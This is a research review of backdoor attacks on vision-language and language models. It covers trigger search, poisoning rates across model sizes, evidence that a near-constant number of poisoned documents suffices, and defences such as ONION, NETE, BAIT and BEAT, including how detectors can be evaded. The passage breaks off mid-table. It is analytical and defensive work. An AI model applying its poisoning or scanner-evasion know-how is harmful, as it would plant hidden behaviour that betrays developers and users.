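Dual-Key gives a partial check because it pairs an ordinary word with an optimised patch. On Qwen, it roughly matched VL-Trojan in this harder test, scoring 33.9% to VL-Trojan's 33.8% on concept substitution and 95.7% to 92.7% on perceptual hijack. On LLaVA, VL-Trojan was well ahead, scoring 62.6% to Dual-Key's 24.7% on concept substitution and 77.8% to 55.5% on perceptual hijack. VL-Trojan's searched string may have contributed to that lead, but the two methods' patches also differed in objective and position.

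### The searched string in the benchmark

*BackdoorVLM* gives few details about the search. According to the supplement, "character-level iterative optimization" produced the text trigger, a string of three letters. The paper does not specify the encoder that scored the candidates, the permitted characters or the length limit, so it is unclear how closely the procedure follows the original.

The string has only three letters, and there are just 17,576 lower-case strings of that length. At 1,000 texts per second and with 100 instructions per candidate, an attacker could score all of them in about half an hour without beam search. The string also looks much like the two-letter fragments that people picked by hand for the benchmark's own four-word trigger. Without the surrogate's scores for other three-letter strings, readers can't tell whether this one was exceptional.

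The benchmark used only this string, so its results on two models and five goals come from repeated tests of one trigger. They can't show how searched strings perform on average.

The training also differs from the original study's, which could hide a benefit of searching. *BackdoorVLM* trains the language model too, so the model can learn to represent almost any trigger more distinctly. The original study kept the language model fixed, and choosing the right string should help most in that case.

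Another experiment in the benchmark shows that results can change considerably depending on which parts of the model are trained. With a noise patch and 5% poisoning on LLaVA, training only the image encoder gave 41.4% for concept substitution, training only the language model gave 64.0%, and training everything gave 77.1%. But the trigger was an image, so the experiment doesn't show how text triggers compare when the language model is fixed.

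### Text optimised with gradients

The domain-shift study is closer to the original setting because Liang and colleagues adjusted only the layers that combine images and text in OpenFlamingo. Its text-only results are the strongest evidence that optimised text can beat hand-picked text in a VLM. Strings from GCG, the gradient-based search, far outperformed fixed words of the same length.

GCG's gradients measure how a token affects a model's output, whereas the character search only looks for strings that change an embedding. GCG's results are therefore not evidence for searching with an encoder's similarity score. The rarity of GCG's special characters could also explain its success.

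Liang and colleagues also rewrote questions in a different style, changing an average of 6.7 characters. This worked poorly even at high poisoning rates, which they attribute to the rewritten questions being too similar to the originals. A small edit can apparently be a strong or very weak trigger, depending on how distinctive the new characters are.

A second test checked whether the triggers still worked when the attacker's questions differed from the user's. Liang and colleagues had language models expand or summarise the training questions, poisoned 5% of the examples and tested the result on COCO. GCG strings held up better than the other text triggers, and the style trigger was sensitive to the change. Their measure amounts to the success rate after the change divided by the rate before it, capped at 1. A trigger that is equally weak before and after the change can therefore score 1,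 so the measure should be read alongside the success rate itself.

The GCG result seems to conflict with one of the paper's main conclusions, that triggers generalise better when they don't depend on a particular model or kind of data. Liang and colleagues classify GCG as a "model-adaptive" attack, yet it was among the most robust. The rarity of its symbols could explain this. If the strings worked mainly because their symbols were unusual, they would depend very little on the model used to find them, and the optimisation would mainly have been a compute-intensive way of finding unusual symbols.

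### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would train the same VLM many times without an image trigger, changing only the text trigger. The rest of the data, including the poisoned images, questions and responses, would stay the same. The text triggers would fall into five groups.

| Group | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Strings with the best surrogate scores | How well the character search works |
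| Random strings from the same set of characters | Whether searching adds anything |
| Strings with poor surrogate scores | Whether the score predicts a successful backdoor |
| Invented words chosen by hand | Whether a person can do as well without a search |
| Ordinary words, both common and rare | How much depends on rarity |

The random strings are the most important control. A searched string differs from an everyday word in both how it was selected and how rare it is, so if it works better, rarity alone could be the reason. Random strings are as rare as searched ones, but nobody has selected them for their effect on an encoder.

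The triggers should match in length, in tokens as well as characters. Exact matches won't always be possible, especially for real words, but the random strings can match the searched ones closely. Every trigger should also appear in the same position. If positions vary, each group should use the same set of positions in both training and testing.

The experiment should cover several poisoning rates, including some at which most triggers fail. Suppose searched strings reach 50% success with 40 poisoned examples, and random strings need 80. Searching would then halve the number of poisoned examples needed. With 200 poisoned examples, both might reach 100%, which would hide this difference.

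The comparison should also include several searched strings and at least twenty random ones, with repeated training runs for each. Even if the search had no effect, a single searched string would beat all twenty random ones about 5% of the time. Repeating the comparison with strings from different surrogates would show whether that result was luck, and the repeated runs would show how much the ASR varies for the same trigger.

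Finally, researchers should run the comparison once with the language model fixed and once with it trainable. The search might help only when the model is fixed and can't adapt its representation of the text to the trigger. Its usefulness would then depend on how developers fine-tune their models, which an attacker who only supplies data usually can't control.

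## Does the attack still work on larger models?

Larger models are not generally safer from backdoors, and in several experiments they learned backdoors more easily than smaller ones. VL-Trojan also worked on all three sizes of OpenFlamingo that Liang and colleagues tried. But that test combined the string found by the search with an image trigger, and the other experiments used different triggers, so the evidence that the string itself works on larger models is indirect.

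"Works on larger models" can mean three things:

- The same poisoned data plants a backdoor in models of every size trained on it.
- A string chosen with a small surrogate also suits a large target.
- A large model needs no more poisoned examples than a small one.

One can be true without the others. For example, a string could work at every model size but need three times as many poisoned examples on a large model as on a small one.

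### Three sizes of OpenFlamingo

Liang and colleagues trained OpenFlamingo models with 3, 4 and 9 billion parameters on poisoned data, using VL-Trojan and the image-only attacks. Most attacks had a higher attack success rate (ASR) on the 9B model than on the 3B model, and Liang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. However, BadNets, the simple image patch, had a higher ASR on the 4B model than on the 9B model, which they take as a sign that the language model's architecture matters too. VL-Trojan had a high ASR on all three models.

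The paper gives these results only as a chart, and its labels for the model sizes are inconsistent. The caption lists 3B, 4B and 9B, the discussion lists 3B, 7B and 9B, and a table of the models lists the largest as 7B. These are probably the same three models, because the 9B version of OpenFlamingo contains a language model with 7 billion parameters. The 3B version contains one with only 1 billion, so the language model, which processes the question, grows sevenfold, more than the labels suggest.

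The 3B and 9B models also differ in more than size. Both use language models from the MPT family, but the 3B model's is instruction-tuned. The 9B model's cross-attention layers are further apart. Training adjusts those layers, so the backdoor forms in a different set of weights. A comparison of three models can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

The attacker in this test knew the image encoder, which all three models share. When the attacker knows the encoder, the optimised image trigger works almost every time without any text, so it could have kept VL-Trojan's success rate high at every size even if the text trigger had stopped working. The test shows that poisoning with the bimodal trigger works on three sizes of model, but it doesn't measure the effect of the text search separately. It also doesn't show whether the 9B model needs more or fewer poisoned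 examples, because Liang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate only on the 3B model.

### A trigger that adds no characters

A more recent paper, *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026), covers a much wider range of model sizes. It used the length of the input as the trigger. The researchers trained models to give the attacker's chosen answer when the input reached a certain number of tokens, without adding any unusual text. This works because language models encode each token's position in the sequence, which already provides information about length.

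The attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100% on all four sizes of Gemma-3 tested, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Clean accuracy on the 12B model fell by only 0.5 percentage points.

The task was sorting news stories into four topics, and an unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's topic for 25% of the triggered inputs. An ASR near 100% is far above that baseline, so every size clearly learned the backdoor, though some may have needed fewer examples than others. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples and found that 90 gave an average ASR of 91.43%, with a spread of 8.49 points.

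These results are evidence about model size, but they don't cover triggers made of characters. Every Transformer has to represent position in some way, whereas a string has to stand out from other text. A large model could therefore learn a length trigger easily but a particular string slowly, or the reverse.

### Do larger models learn backdoors more easily?

Many of the attacks on OpenFlamingo and Gemma-3 succeeded almost every time, which makes it hard to compare model sizes. Experiments in which some models fail are more informative. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports two such experiments, which found opposite effects of model size.

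Both used Tk-Instruct, a family of text models trained to follow instructions, at sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the trigger was the name of a film character, and Wan and colleagues wanted the model to judge any text that mentioned him as positive. They put 100 poisoned examples into a training set of roughly 5,000, then tested the models on negative texts from thirteen tasks that were not in the training data.

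The 3B model misjudged 92.8% of these texts, more than twice the rate of the 770M model. The 11B model's rate was similar to that of the 3B model, which had little room to rise. The gap between the 770M and 3B models also appeared when the attacker used only correctly labelled examples. The 770M model then misjudged 24.8% of the texts, compared with 55.6% in the main test of that method.

In the second experiment, the trigger was meant to ruin the model's answer on any task, such as translating or summarising. Wan and colleagues measured how far scores fell when the trigger appeared. The 770M model lost 36.9 points on average and the 11B model lost 25.0, so here the attack did less damage to the largest model. An unpoisoned model lost about 8 points, because inserting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong.

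Wan and colleagues emphasise the first result and call the trend alarming. But results could vary a lot between training runs. In the first experiment, the 11B model's success rate did not rise steadily as the number of poisoned examples increased, and the 3B model's rose steadily only when averaged over three runs.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize Wan and colleagues for testing three model sizes from one family and giving no error bars. Bowen's team fine-tuned 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were harmful.

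They scored each model's bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning, then estimated how the increase depended on size, allowing for differences between model families and poisoning rates. The table converts their estimates into the expected change for a model ten times larger, assuming they used natural logarithms. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1. The p-value is the chance of finding a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

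| What the harmful examples teach | Trigger | Extra increase for a tenfold larger model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering dangerous requests | None | 0.145 | 0.001 |
| Hostility towards one politician | None beyond the topic | 0.092 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code | A particular year in the prompt | 0.055 | 0.129 |

Only the last row describes a backdoor in the usual sense, and it has the weakest evidence. Bowen and colleagues call that evidence inconclusive but suggestive. Their results are much stronger evidence that large models pick up harmful behaviour in general than that these models learn to connect it to a trigger.

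The Gemma-2 family showed the opposite trend on the first two tasks, with larger models learning less of the bad behaviour. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the backdoor is statistically significant after every pass through the data except the first, but excluding the family that least fits the overall pattern is bound to make that pattern look stronger. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma-2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust, or that Google's use of distillation to train the family may be responsible.

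They also fine-tuned four OpenAI models. Only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor, to a moderate degree, at a 2% poisoning rate. OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes, but GPT-4o mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, so this is another case where the larger model was not clearly the easier target.

Larger models tend to learn bad behaviour faster than smaller ones. A likely reason is that they learn most things from fewer examples. The exceptions are large enough that an attacker couldn't assume a particular larger model would learn a particular trigger faster.

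### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Every training set in the experiments by Bowen and colleagues had 5,000 examples, so a rate of 0.5% always meant 25 harmful examples and a rate of 2% always meant 100. Their results therefore can't show whether the number or the rate matters. This is important for large models because developers usually train them on more data. An attacker would have to plant more examples as the dataset grows if a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number.

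In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the attack still works on larger models. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Some training documents contained a fixed trigger string followed by gibberish, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the string appeared in the prompt.

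They planted 100, 250 or 500 of these documents and trained three models for each combination of model size and number of documents. Including extra runs on half or double the usual amount of text, they trained 72 models. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250 or 500. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks caused a rise of more than 200.

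The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The table compares what the experiment required with what a fixed share would have required.

| Model | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2B | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | About 830 |
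| 7B | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13B | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both the 600M model and the 13B model. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker would have needed more than twenty times as many documents for the larger model.

The exact threshold could still vary with model size, because it might lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. One model might need 110 and another 240. Training with 500 documents suggests that the variation is smaller than that, because models of different sizes began to produce gibberish after seeing similar numbers of poisoned examples.

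The larger models in these runs were also trained on more text, so two effects could have cancelled out. Larger models might learn from fewer examples, while the extra clean text might dilute the poison. The runs on half or double the usual text are evidence against strong dilution, as are fine-tuning experiments in which Souly and colleagues changed only the amount of data.

In one of these experiments, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger phrase appeared, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

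In another, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They fitted a formula to the results, with *n* for the size of the dataset and *m* for the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{ASR}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

By this formula, an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so the number is nearly constant. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one shouldn't be used to predict what happens far outside the range they tested.

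A fixed number makes sense because most clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they teach the model little about how to respond to it. Clean examples that do contain it can weaken the attack. When Wen and colleagues increased the number of added ordinary examples with exactly the trigger length from 20 to 100, the ASR for that trigger fell from 96.88% to 78.12%. A very short string could have the same problem in a huge dataset, where it would appear by accident more often. A longer nonsense string would rarely appear by accident.

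The published results for *VL-Trojan* also fit a fixed number of poisoned examples better than a fixed share, although Liang and colleagues do not discuss this. The BadNets patch did far better with 116 poisoned examples in Spot the Difference than with about 58 in LADD (26.80% against 0.66% on COCO), even though Spot the Difference had the lower poisoning rate. The two datasets are for different tasks, so this is only weak evidence.

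### The number depends on the backdoor

Training settings alone can change the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs severalfold, so a near-constant number across model sizes does not mean that 250 are enough for any backdoor. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20. If a developer fine-tunes a large model at a lower learning rate than it uses for a small one, the large model might need more poisoned examples for that reason alone.

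The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour being trained. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a language-model agent issue a hidden tool call (a command to another program). Across 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, success was predicted by the number of poisoned examples and not by their share of the data, which agrees with Souly and colleagues. But this backdoor needed many more examples than theirs. No run with fewer than 750 reached an ASR of 90%, even when nearly half of the data was poison, and success became common only at about 1,000. These results support a fixed number across datasets, but all the runs used one size of model, so they don't show whether the number stays fixed as models grow.

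*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a backdoor that was even harder to plant with little data. The poison was in the pretraining text, and the models then went through several more training stages, ending with reinforcement learning. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, after the final stage the trigger worked in at least one of 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

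These low success rates are consistent with the attack needing a fixed number of poisoned documents, because lowering the poisoning rate in a given dataset also lowers the number of poisoned documents. They suggest that the number that makes a model produce gibberish straight after pretraining may be too small to teach it a complex behaviour that has to survive further training. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact values may not be reliable.

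Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more data. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the 72 billion of the largest model that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned. The trend may continue above 13 billion parameters, but Souly and colleagues didn't test that.

### Strings found with a small model

No one has tested whether a trigger string found by searching with a small model also works on a large one. *VL-Trojan* tested surrogate CLIP models of several sizes but only one target model, and the two target models in *BackdoorVLM* both had about 7 billion parameters.

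Some strings may carry over to larger models. Models in one family often share a tokenizer, so a string breaks into the same tokens in the small model and the large one. If the string works mainly because those tokens rarely occur together, it should be unusual for both. But the search selects a string for its effect on a particular encoder's embedding, and a larger encoder may respond differently, so the best of a thousand strings on the small model could be average on the large one.

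Before training anything, researchers could check this with little compute by scoring the same 1,000 strings with a small and a large text encoder from one family and comparing the rankings. With 100 questions per string, this would take 100,000 runs of each encoder, plus 100 for the clean questions. Similar rankings would show that the search result carries over between encoders. Researchers would still need to train models to show that the highest-ranked strings make better backdoors.

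We also do not know how many poisoned examples a searched string needs at each model size. On the 3B version of OpenFlamingo, the string alone failed with about 58 poisoned examples. If larger models learn from fewer examples, the same string and examples might work on the 9B version. Liang and colleagues had what they needed to test this, but their size test used both triggers.

A useful version of the experiment would leave out the image trigger, include random strings, and train all three model sizes with, say, 30, 60, 120 and 240 poisoned examples, several times each. If larger models learn random strings just as quickly, an attacker with a large target would have even less reason to search for a trigger.

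## How can such triggers be detected or removed?

A short, unusual string that never changes makes the question around it improbable and recurs in identical form across the poisoned examples. In VL-Trojan's captioning data, every copy also comes with the same kind of false response. A searched character trigger should therefore be easier to catch than a natural phrase or a writing style. But researchers have mostly tested text defences on words, sentences and styles, and *BackdoorVLM* did not evaluate defences. Liang and colleagues came closest to testing a defence against VL-Trojan when they added clean examples to the prompt, which did not stop the attack.

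### Odd words in the training data

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that make a text harder for a language model to predict. They measure the perplexity of the whole text, delete one word and measure again. The word's suspicion score is

$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ is the perplexity without word *i*. Deleting an ordinary word changes little, while deleting a nonsense word makes the text much more predictable. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold. It uses GPT-2 for the measurements, so the defender needs no access to the suspect model and no list of known triggers.

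A trigger string should raise a text's perplexity most when the text is short. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. Suppose ordinary tokens have a surprise of 3 and the string is one token with a surprise of 12. Adding the string to a five-token question raises the perplexity from about 20 to 90, but adding it to a 100-token text raises it only to about 22. Questions about photographs are usually short, which helps the defender.

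Qi and colleagues mainly used ONION to clean incoming text. Across five attacks on two types of classifier, it lowered the ASR by up to 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by 0.99 points. In the attack most similar to a searched string, they inserted a single rare word into film reviews. ONION removed the word from 690 of 912 reviews. The attack always succeeded when the word stayed in, and 18% of the time when ONION removed it. The classifier was about 91% accurate, so ordinary mistakes probably explain much of that 18%. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, ONION lowered the same classifier's ASR by only 24 points, because deleting one word from an out-of-place sentence leaves the rest.

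The same scores can be used to clean training data, but false alarms then matter more. ONION removed at least one word from 29% of the clean film reviews. If the rates were the same for VL-Trojan's captioning data, discarding every example with a suspicious word would remove about 90 of the 116 poisoned examples and more than 6,600 clean ones.

About 26 poisoned examples would remain. That is probably too few for the string, which failed by itself with about 58. It could still be enough for the image trigger, since VL-Trojan's attack success rate was above 80% with 23 examples when the attacker knew the image encoder. Deleting only the suspicious words would keep more of the clean data, but it would also leave all 116 patched images and false captions in place, so it wouldn't stop a bimodal attack whose image trigger works alone.

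Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025) later found ONION less reliable. In *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, they compared several ways of ranking texts by how suspicious they are. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned text ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives results for rare-word triggers, including those for their own method, NETE, which measures how a text responds to small changes.

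| Method | Fake-news dataset | Toxic-language dataset | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| NETE | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

ONION did worse than measuring the probability of the whole text. It was barely better than guessing on the toxic-language posts, even though they were the shortest texts. These posts come from Twitter, where slang and misspellings are common, so an inserted rare word stands out less. Instructions for describing photographs are more uniform, which should make a nonsense string easier to find, but these tests don't measure that.

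Repetition can also reveal a trigger. Qi and colleagues describe BKI, an earlier method that searches the training data for frequent words with an unusual influence on the model, then discards every example containing them. The method is well suited to finding a fixed string because all the poisoned examples contain it.

The false responses also repeat. Liang and colleagues built the ones in the captioning data from a template, such as a sentence saying that the image shows a photo of a banana. Counting repeated responses would easily reveal more than a hundred near-identical captions attached to unrelated photographs, whatever the trigger was.

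### Could the search itself expose the string?

The character search picks a string because it moves a question's embedding a long way, and a defender can measure embeddings too. Liang and colleagues propose a filter based on this idea, but only for images. The defender would embed every training image and compare all the pairs, about 269 million for the captioning data. Images with the same optimised patch should have similar embeddings, so the filter lists the most similar pairs. Two clean photographs can also be alike, so the filter discards only the listed images that differ from most of the dataset.

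Liang and colleagues did not test this filter. Their other results suggest that it would work best when the attacker optimised the patch on the target's own encoder. In the surrogate test, images with patches made on other encoders stayed mixed with the clean ones, so a filter using the target's encoder would probably miss them. The string also made the greatest difference in attacks with these patches.

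Filtering the questions in the same way is harder. The search compares each question with its own clean version, which the defender doesn't have. Suppose the string lowers a question's similarity to its clean version to 0.70, while two ordinary questions typically have a similarity of 0.60. The poisoned question would then not stand out from the rest. The poisoned questions may not resemble one another either, since nothing in the text search makes them more alike.

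A defender without the clean version of the text could delete each word in turn and measure how far the embedding moves. This would be ONION with the attacker's own score in place of perplexity. A string chosen to disrupt CLIP should score highly if the defender uses CLIP or a similar encoder, but deleting an important word such as "picture" would also move the embedding.

Liang and colleagues do not measure whether the separation exposes the text trigger. A fair test would be to run the same filter on searched strings and random strings of equal length. If the filter caught more of the searched strings, the search would help the attacker only if the gain in ASR outweighed the higher risk of detection.

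A defender could also use features from inside the suspect model instead of embeddings from an outside encoder. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) proposes a feature-based defence against text backdoors. For a VLM, such a defence would measure how the layers that have to recognise the string respond to it, rather than how CLIP does. The defender would need access to those layers.

### Correcting and normalising the question

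A company that has already deployed a model can alter each question before it reaches the model. Character normalisation replaces look-alike letters from other scripts with standard ones and deletes characters that take up no space. This should disable the look-alike and invisible triggers in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* and *BadNL*. It would leave ordinary letters unchanged, so it would probably not affect the searched string in *BackdoorVLM*, which consisted only of three letters.

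Spelling correction is more promising because a meaningless string is not in the dictionary. The corrector might replace it with a similar word, and the model would then receive different tokens from those in the poisoned examples. But the corrector may also change product names, abbreviations and foreign words that are missing from the dictionary, which is a problem because users often ask about text in a photograph.

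Correcting the training data as well as the questions could turn an ordinary word into the trigger, if the corrector replaced the string with that same word in every poisoned example. Users might then set off the backdoor by accident. Removing the unknown string, or setting the example aside for inspection, avoids this problem.

### Small changes to the input

A defender can disable the backdoor by making small changes to every question, if those changes break the trigger. If the trigger survives changes that would alter the model's response to other inputs, the defender can detect it by that stability.

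A one-character change might well stop a fixed-string trigger from working. It can change how the string is split into tokens, and the poisoned examples contain only the original version, so training does little to make the model respond to a variant. One change also replaces a larger share of a shorter string. But models sometimes respond to partial triggers. Yang and colleagues found that shortened versions of their cinema sentence set off the backdoor.

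Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, found that planted triggers were fairly robust to small edits. They used five 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models from a competition. The organisers had poisoned the models so that a secret string made them give harmful answers, and the contestants had searched for strings with the same effect. Bhasin and colleagues edited both kinds of string and measured how much the harmfulness of the answers changed.

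The character edits changed letter case or added a symbol. The larger edits added a harmless phrase, such as a request to be concise. The table shows the percentage change in the harmfulness score, with the average for the contestants' strings.

| Model | Planted trigger, character edits | Contestants' strings, character edits | Planted trigger, added phrase | Contestants' strings, added phrase |
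|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 44% | 7% | 136% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% | 5% | 28% |
| 3 | 9% | 29% | 27% | 78% |
| 4 | 16% | 56% | 73% | 141% |
| 5 | 25% | 42% | 24% | 54% |

The planted trigger changed less in every comparison. Ranking strings by their stability separated planted triggers from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 for character edits and 0.90 for added phrases. VL-Trojan's string comes from a search, but the attacker then plants it through training, so it counts as planted here.

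This doesn't show that a string found by the search would still work with one letter changed. The study's edits never replaced one letter with another, and its planted triggers were 7 to 20 characters long, whereas a single replacement would change a third of a three-letter string. The AUROC values are also rough because the study had only five planted triggers.

Other perturbation methods check whether the model's prediction is too stable. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes STRIP, which makes several altered copies of an input and measures how much the predictions vary, since a trigger tends to force the same prediction every time. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* describes RAP, which adds a specially constructed word that lowers a classifier's confidence on clean texts but has little effect on triggered ones. In tests by Peng and colleagues, STRIP clearly separated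 clean texts from those with word, sentence or syntactic triggers, but not from those with style triggers. A trigger that is a fixed string should therefore be one of the easier kinds to detect.

However, these methods don't transfer directly to captioning, because a stable answer is normal there. If the photograph shows a dog, rewording the question should not change the answer.

NETE, the method from Peng and colleagues, needs no access to the suspect model. A masked-word model refills about 10% of the words in a text, and GPT-2 compares the probability of the original with the average for the altered copies:

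$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Here *x* is the original text and the $\tilde{x}_i$ are its *k* altered copies. Natural text usually becomes less probable when a model replaces some of its words, so *d* is fairly large. A text with a trigger is already improbable, and changing it lowers the probability less. In an invented example, the log probability of a clean question might fall from −20 to an average of −26, a drop of 6, while that of a question with a trigger falls from −35 to −37, a drop of 2. About 50 copies were enough for stable results.

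NETE beat ONION on rare words, but word triggers were among its harder cases. For text rewritten as poetry, its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.96. It also beat ONION on 13 datasets with newer attacks on language models, where NETE scored 0.72 to 0.99 and ONION scored 0.49 to 0.81.

The AUROC scores don't depend on a threshold, but a working filter needs one. When Peng and colleagues set the threshold using known word triggers and applied it to other kinds of trigger, most of NETE's advantage disappeared: it averaged 0.77 and ONION 0.76. The tests did not include a character string found by search.

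### Looking for the attacker's output

A defender who has the trained model can try to recover the trigger from it. Bhasin and colleagues did this with 12 language models, six of them poisoned. They had each model generate text from different starting tokens, looked for long runs of text that it produced with unusual confidence, and tested these candidates with small edits. One version of the method ranked all six poisoned models above all six clean ones. The other had an AUROC of 0.97, equivalent to misordering one of the 36 pairs of poisoned and clean models.

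This worked because the models could reproduce their triggers, which were mostly ordinary sentences. VL-Trojan's training objective covers only the response, so the model learns to answer a question containing the string but not to write the string itself. Its generated text may therefore never reveal the trigger, and the false response is a better thing to look for.

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner that detects backdoors using the fact that a language model learns to predict each word of a response from the words before it. If every poisoned response tells the user to click the same link, the model learns that sequence so well that supplying "Click" may be enough to make it produce the rest, even without the trigger.

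The BAIT scanner takes 20 harmless prompts, adds the same first token to the model's answer in each, and averages the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts. If the added token is "Click", for example, a clean model continues differently depending on whether the prompt was about national parks, cooking or the news, while a model poisoned with an attacker's sentence that starts with "Click" tends to continue with that sentence whatever the prompt. BAIT repeats this for every possible first token and extends the promising sequences to up to 20 tokens. It scores the model by the average probability along the best sequence and flags it as poisoned if the score is above 0.9.

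Trying every first token takes much less computation than trying every sentence. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token outputs, but only 32,000 first tokens.

The most probable next token can be misleading, so BAIT sometimes looks one token further ahead. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the most likely words after "We" were "are", with a probability of 0.26, and "have", with 0.17. BAIT chose "have" because the next word of the attacker's sentence then had a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17.

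Shen and colleagues tested 153 models:

| Models | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, main comparison | 122 | Average AUROC of 0.98; five other methods averaged 0.61 |
| Larger open models | 20 | All classified correctly |
| Models for four other attacks | 8 | Poisoned models scored 0.91 to 0.94, clean ones 0.23 to 0.57 |
| OpenAI models poisoned through fine-tuning | 3 | All scored above 0.99 |

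The precision and recall figures for the 122 models imply two mistakes, one missed backdoor and one false alarm. A scan took about 13 minutes on average, but more than an hour and a half for the largest Gemma model, partly because its vocabulary is larger.

Most of the triggers were phrases or sentences, but one attack used a two-letter nonsense word, which is close to a short character trigger, to make a translation model refuse. BAIT gave that poisoned model a score of 0.944. How the attacker chose the trigger should matter little, since BAIT doesn't search for the trigger. Shen and colleagues also tested an attack designed to avoid detection. Its score fell below the detection threshold only after the attack changed 40% of the training data, by which point the model had lost about a third of its clean performance.

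BAIT needs the model's output probabilities and works best when the attacker's output is always the same. VL-Trojan's captioning attack has a nearly fixed output, but its false caption begins much as an ordinary caption might. Many different objects could follow that opening, depending on the photograph, so "banana" might not stand out without the trigger. Shen and colleagues did not test VLMs, so it is unclear how serious this problem is. The concept-substitution attack in *BackdoorVLM* would be even harder to detect, because its answers vary and only one word in them is false.

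### Probing a model through its answers

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a defence for companies that use a model through an online service that returns only text. It covers backdoors that make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present.

The defender first picks a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. When a user sends a message, BEAT attaches it to the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. If the model refuses the probe ten times out of ten alone, but only three times out of ten with the user's message attached, the message probably contains a trigger. An ordinary message, or even another harmful request, has little effect on how often the model refuses.

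BEAT collects several answers with and without the message, compares the embeddings of their opening words, and flags the message if the difference is large enough. Yi and colleagues report an average AUROC above 99.6% across eight attacks and three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. One of their triggers was a phrase of three invented words, which is fixed and rare, like a string found by character-by-character search.

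BEAT would not detect the "banana" backdoor, because that trigger doesn't affect refusals. BEAT's design suits only one of the five attack goals in *BackdoorVLM*, the jailbreak. But the same idea could work with a different probe, such as a photograph that the defender knows contains only a dog. If the model is given this photograph with the user's question and describes a banana, the question is suspicious. This should work for a bimodal trigger if its text part is effective alone, as VL-Trojan's mostly was in *BackdoorVLM*.

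### Weakening or removing the backdoor

Besides the image filter, Liang and colleagues suggest weakening VL-Trojan by adding noise to the training images, or transforming them, so that the patch no longer affects the encoder consistently. They did not test this, and it would leave the text trigger unchanged.

Another possible defence is to put detailed instructions and clean examples in the prompt. There is some evidence on this from a test that used between zero and four clean examples. The baseline attacks succeeded less often as the number of examples grew, but VL-Trojan's success rate remained high. The attacker in this test knew the image encoder and used both the image and text triggers, so the result may be weak evidence about the text trigger alone. The test does show that a few clean examples are not a reliable defence against the full attack.

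Further training on clean data is an obvious way to remove a backdoor from the model itself. Qi and colleagues tested poisoned BERT classifiers with and without this extra training. The table shows the results without ONION.

| Trigger and dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
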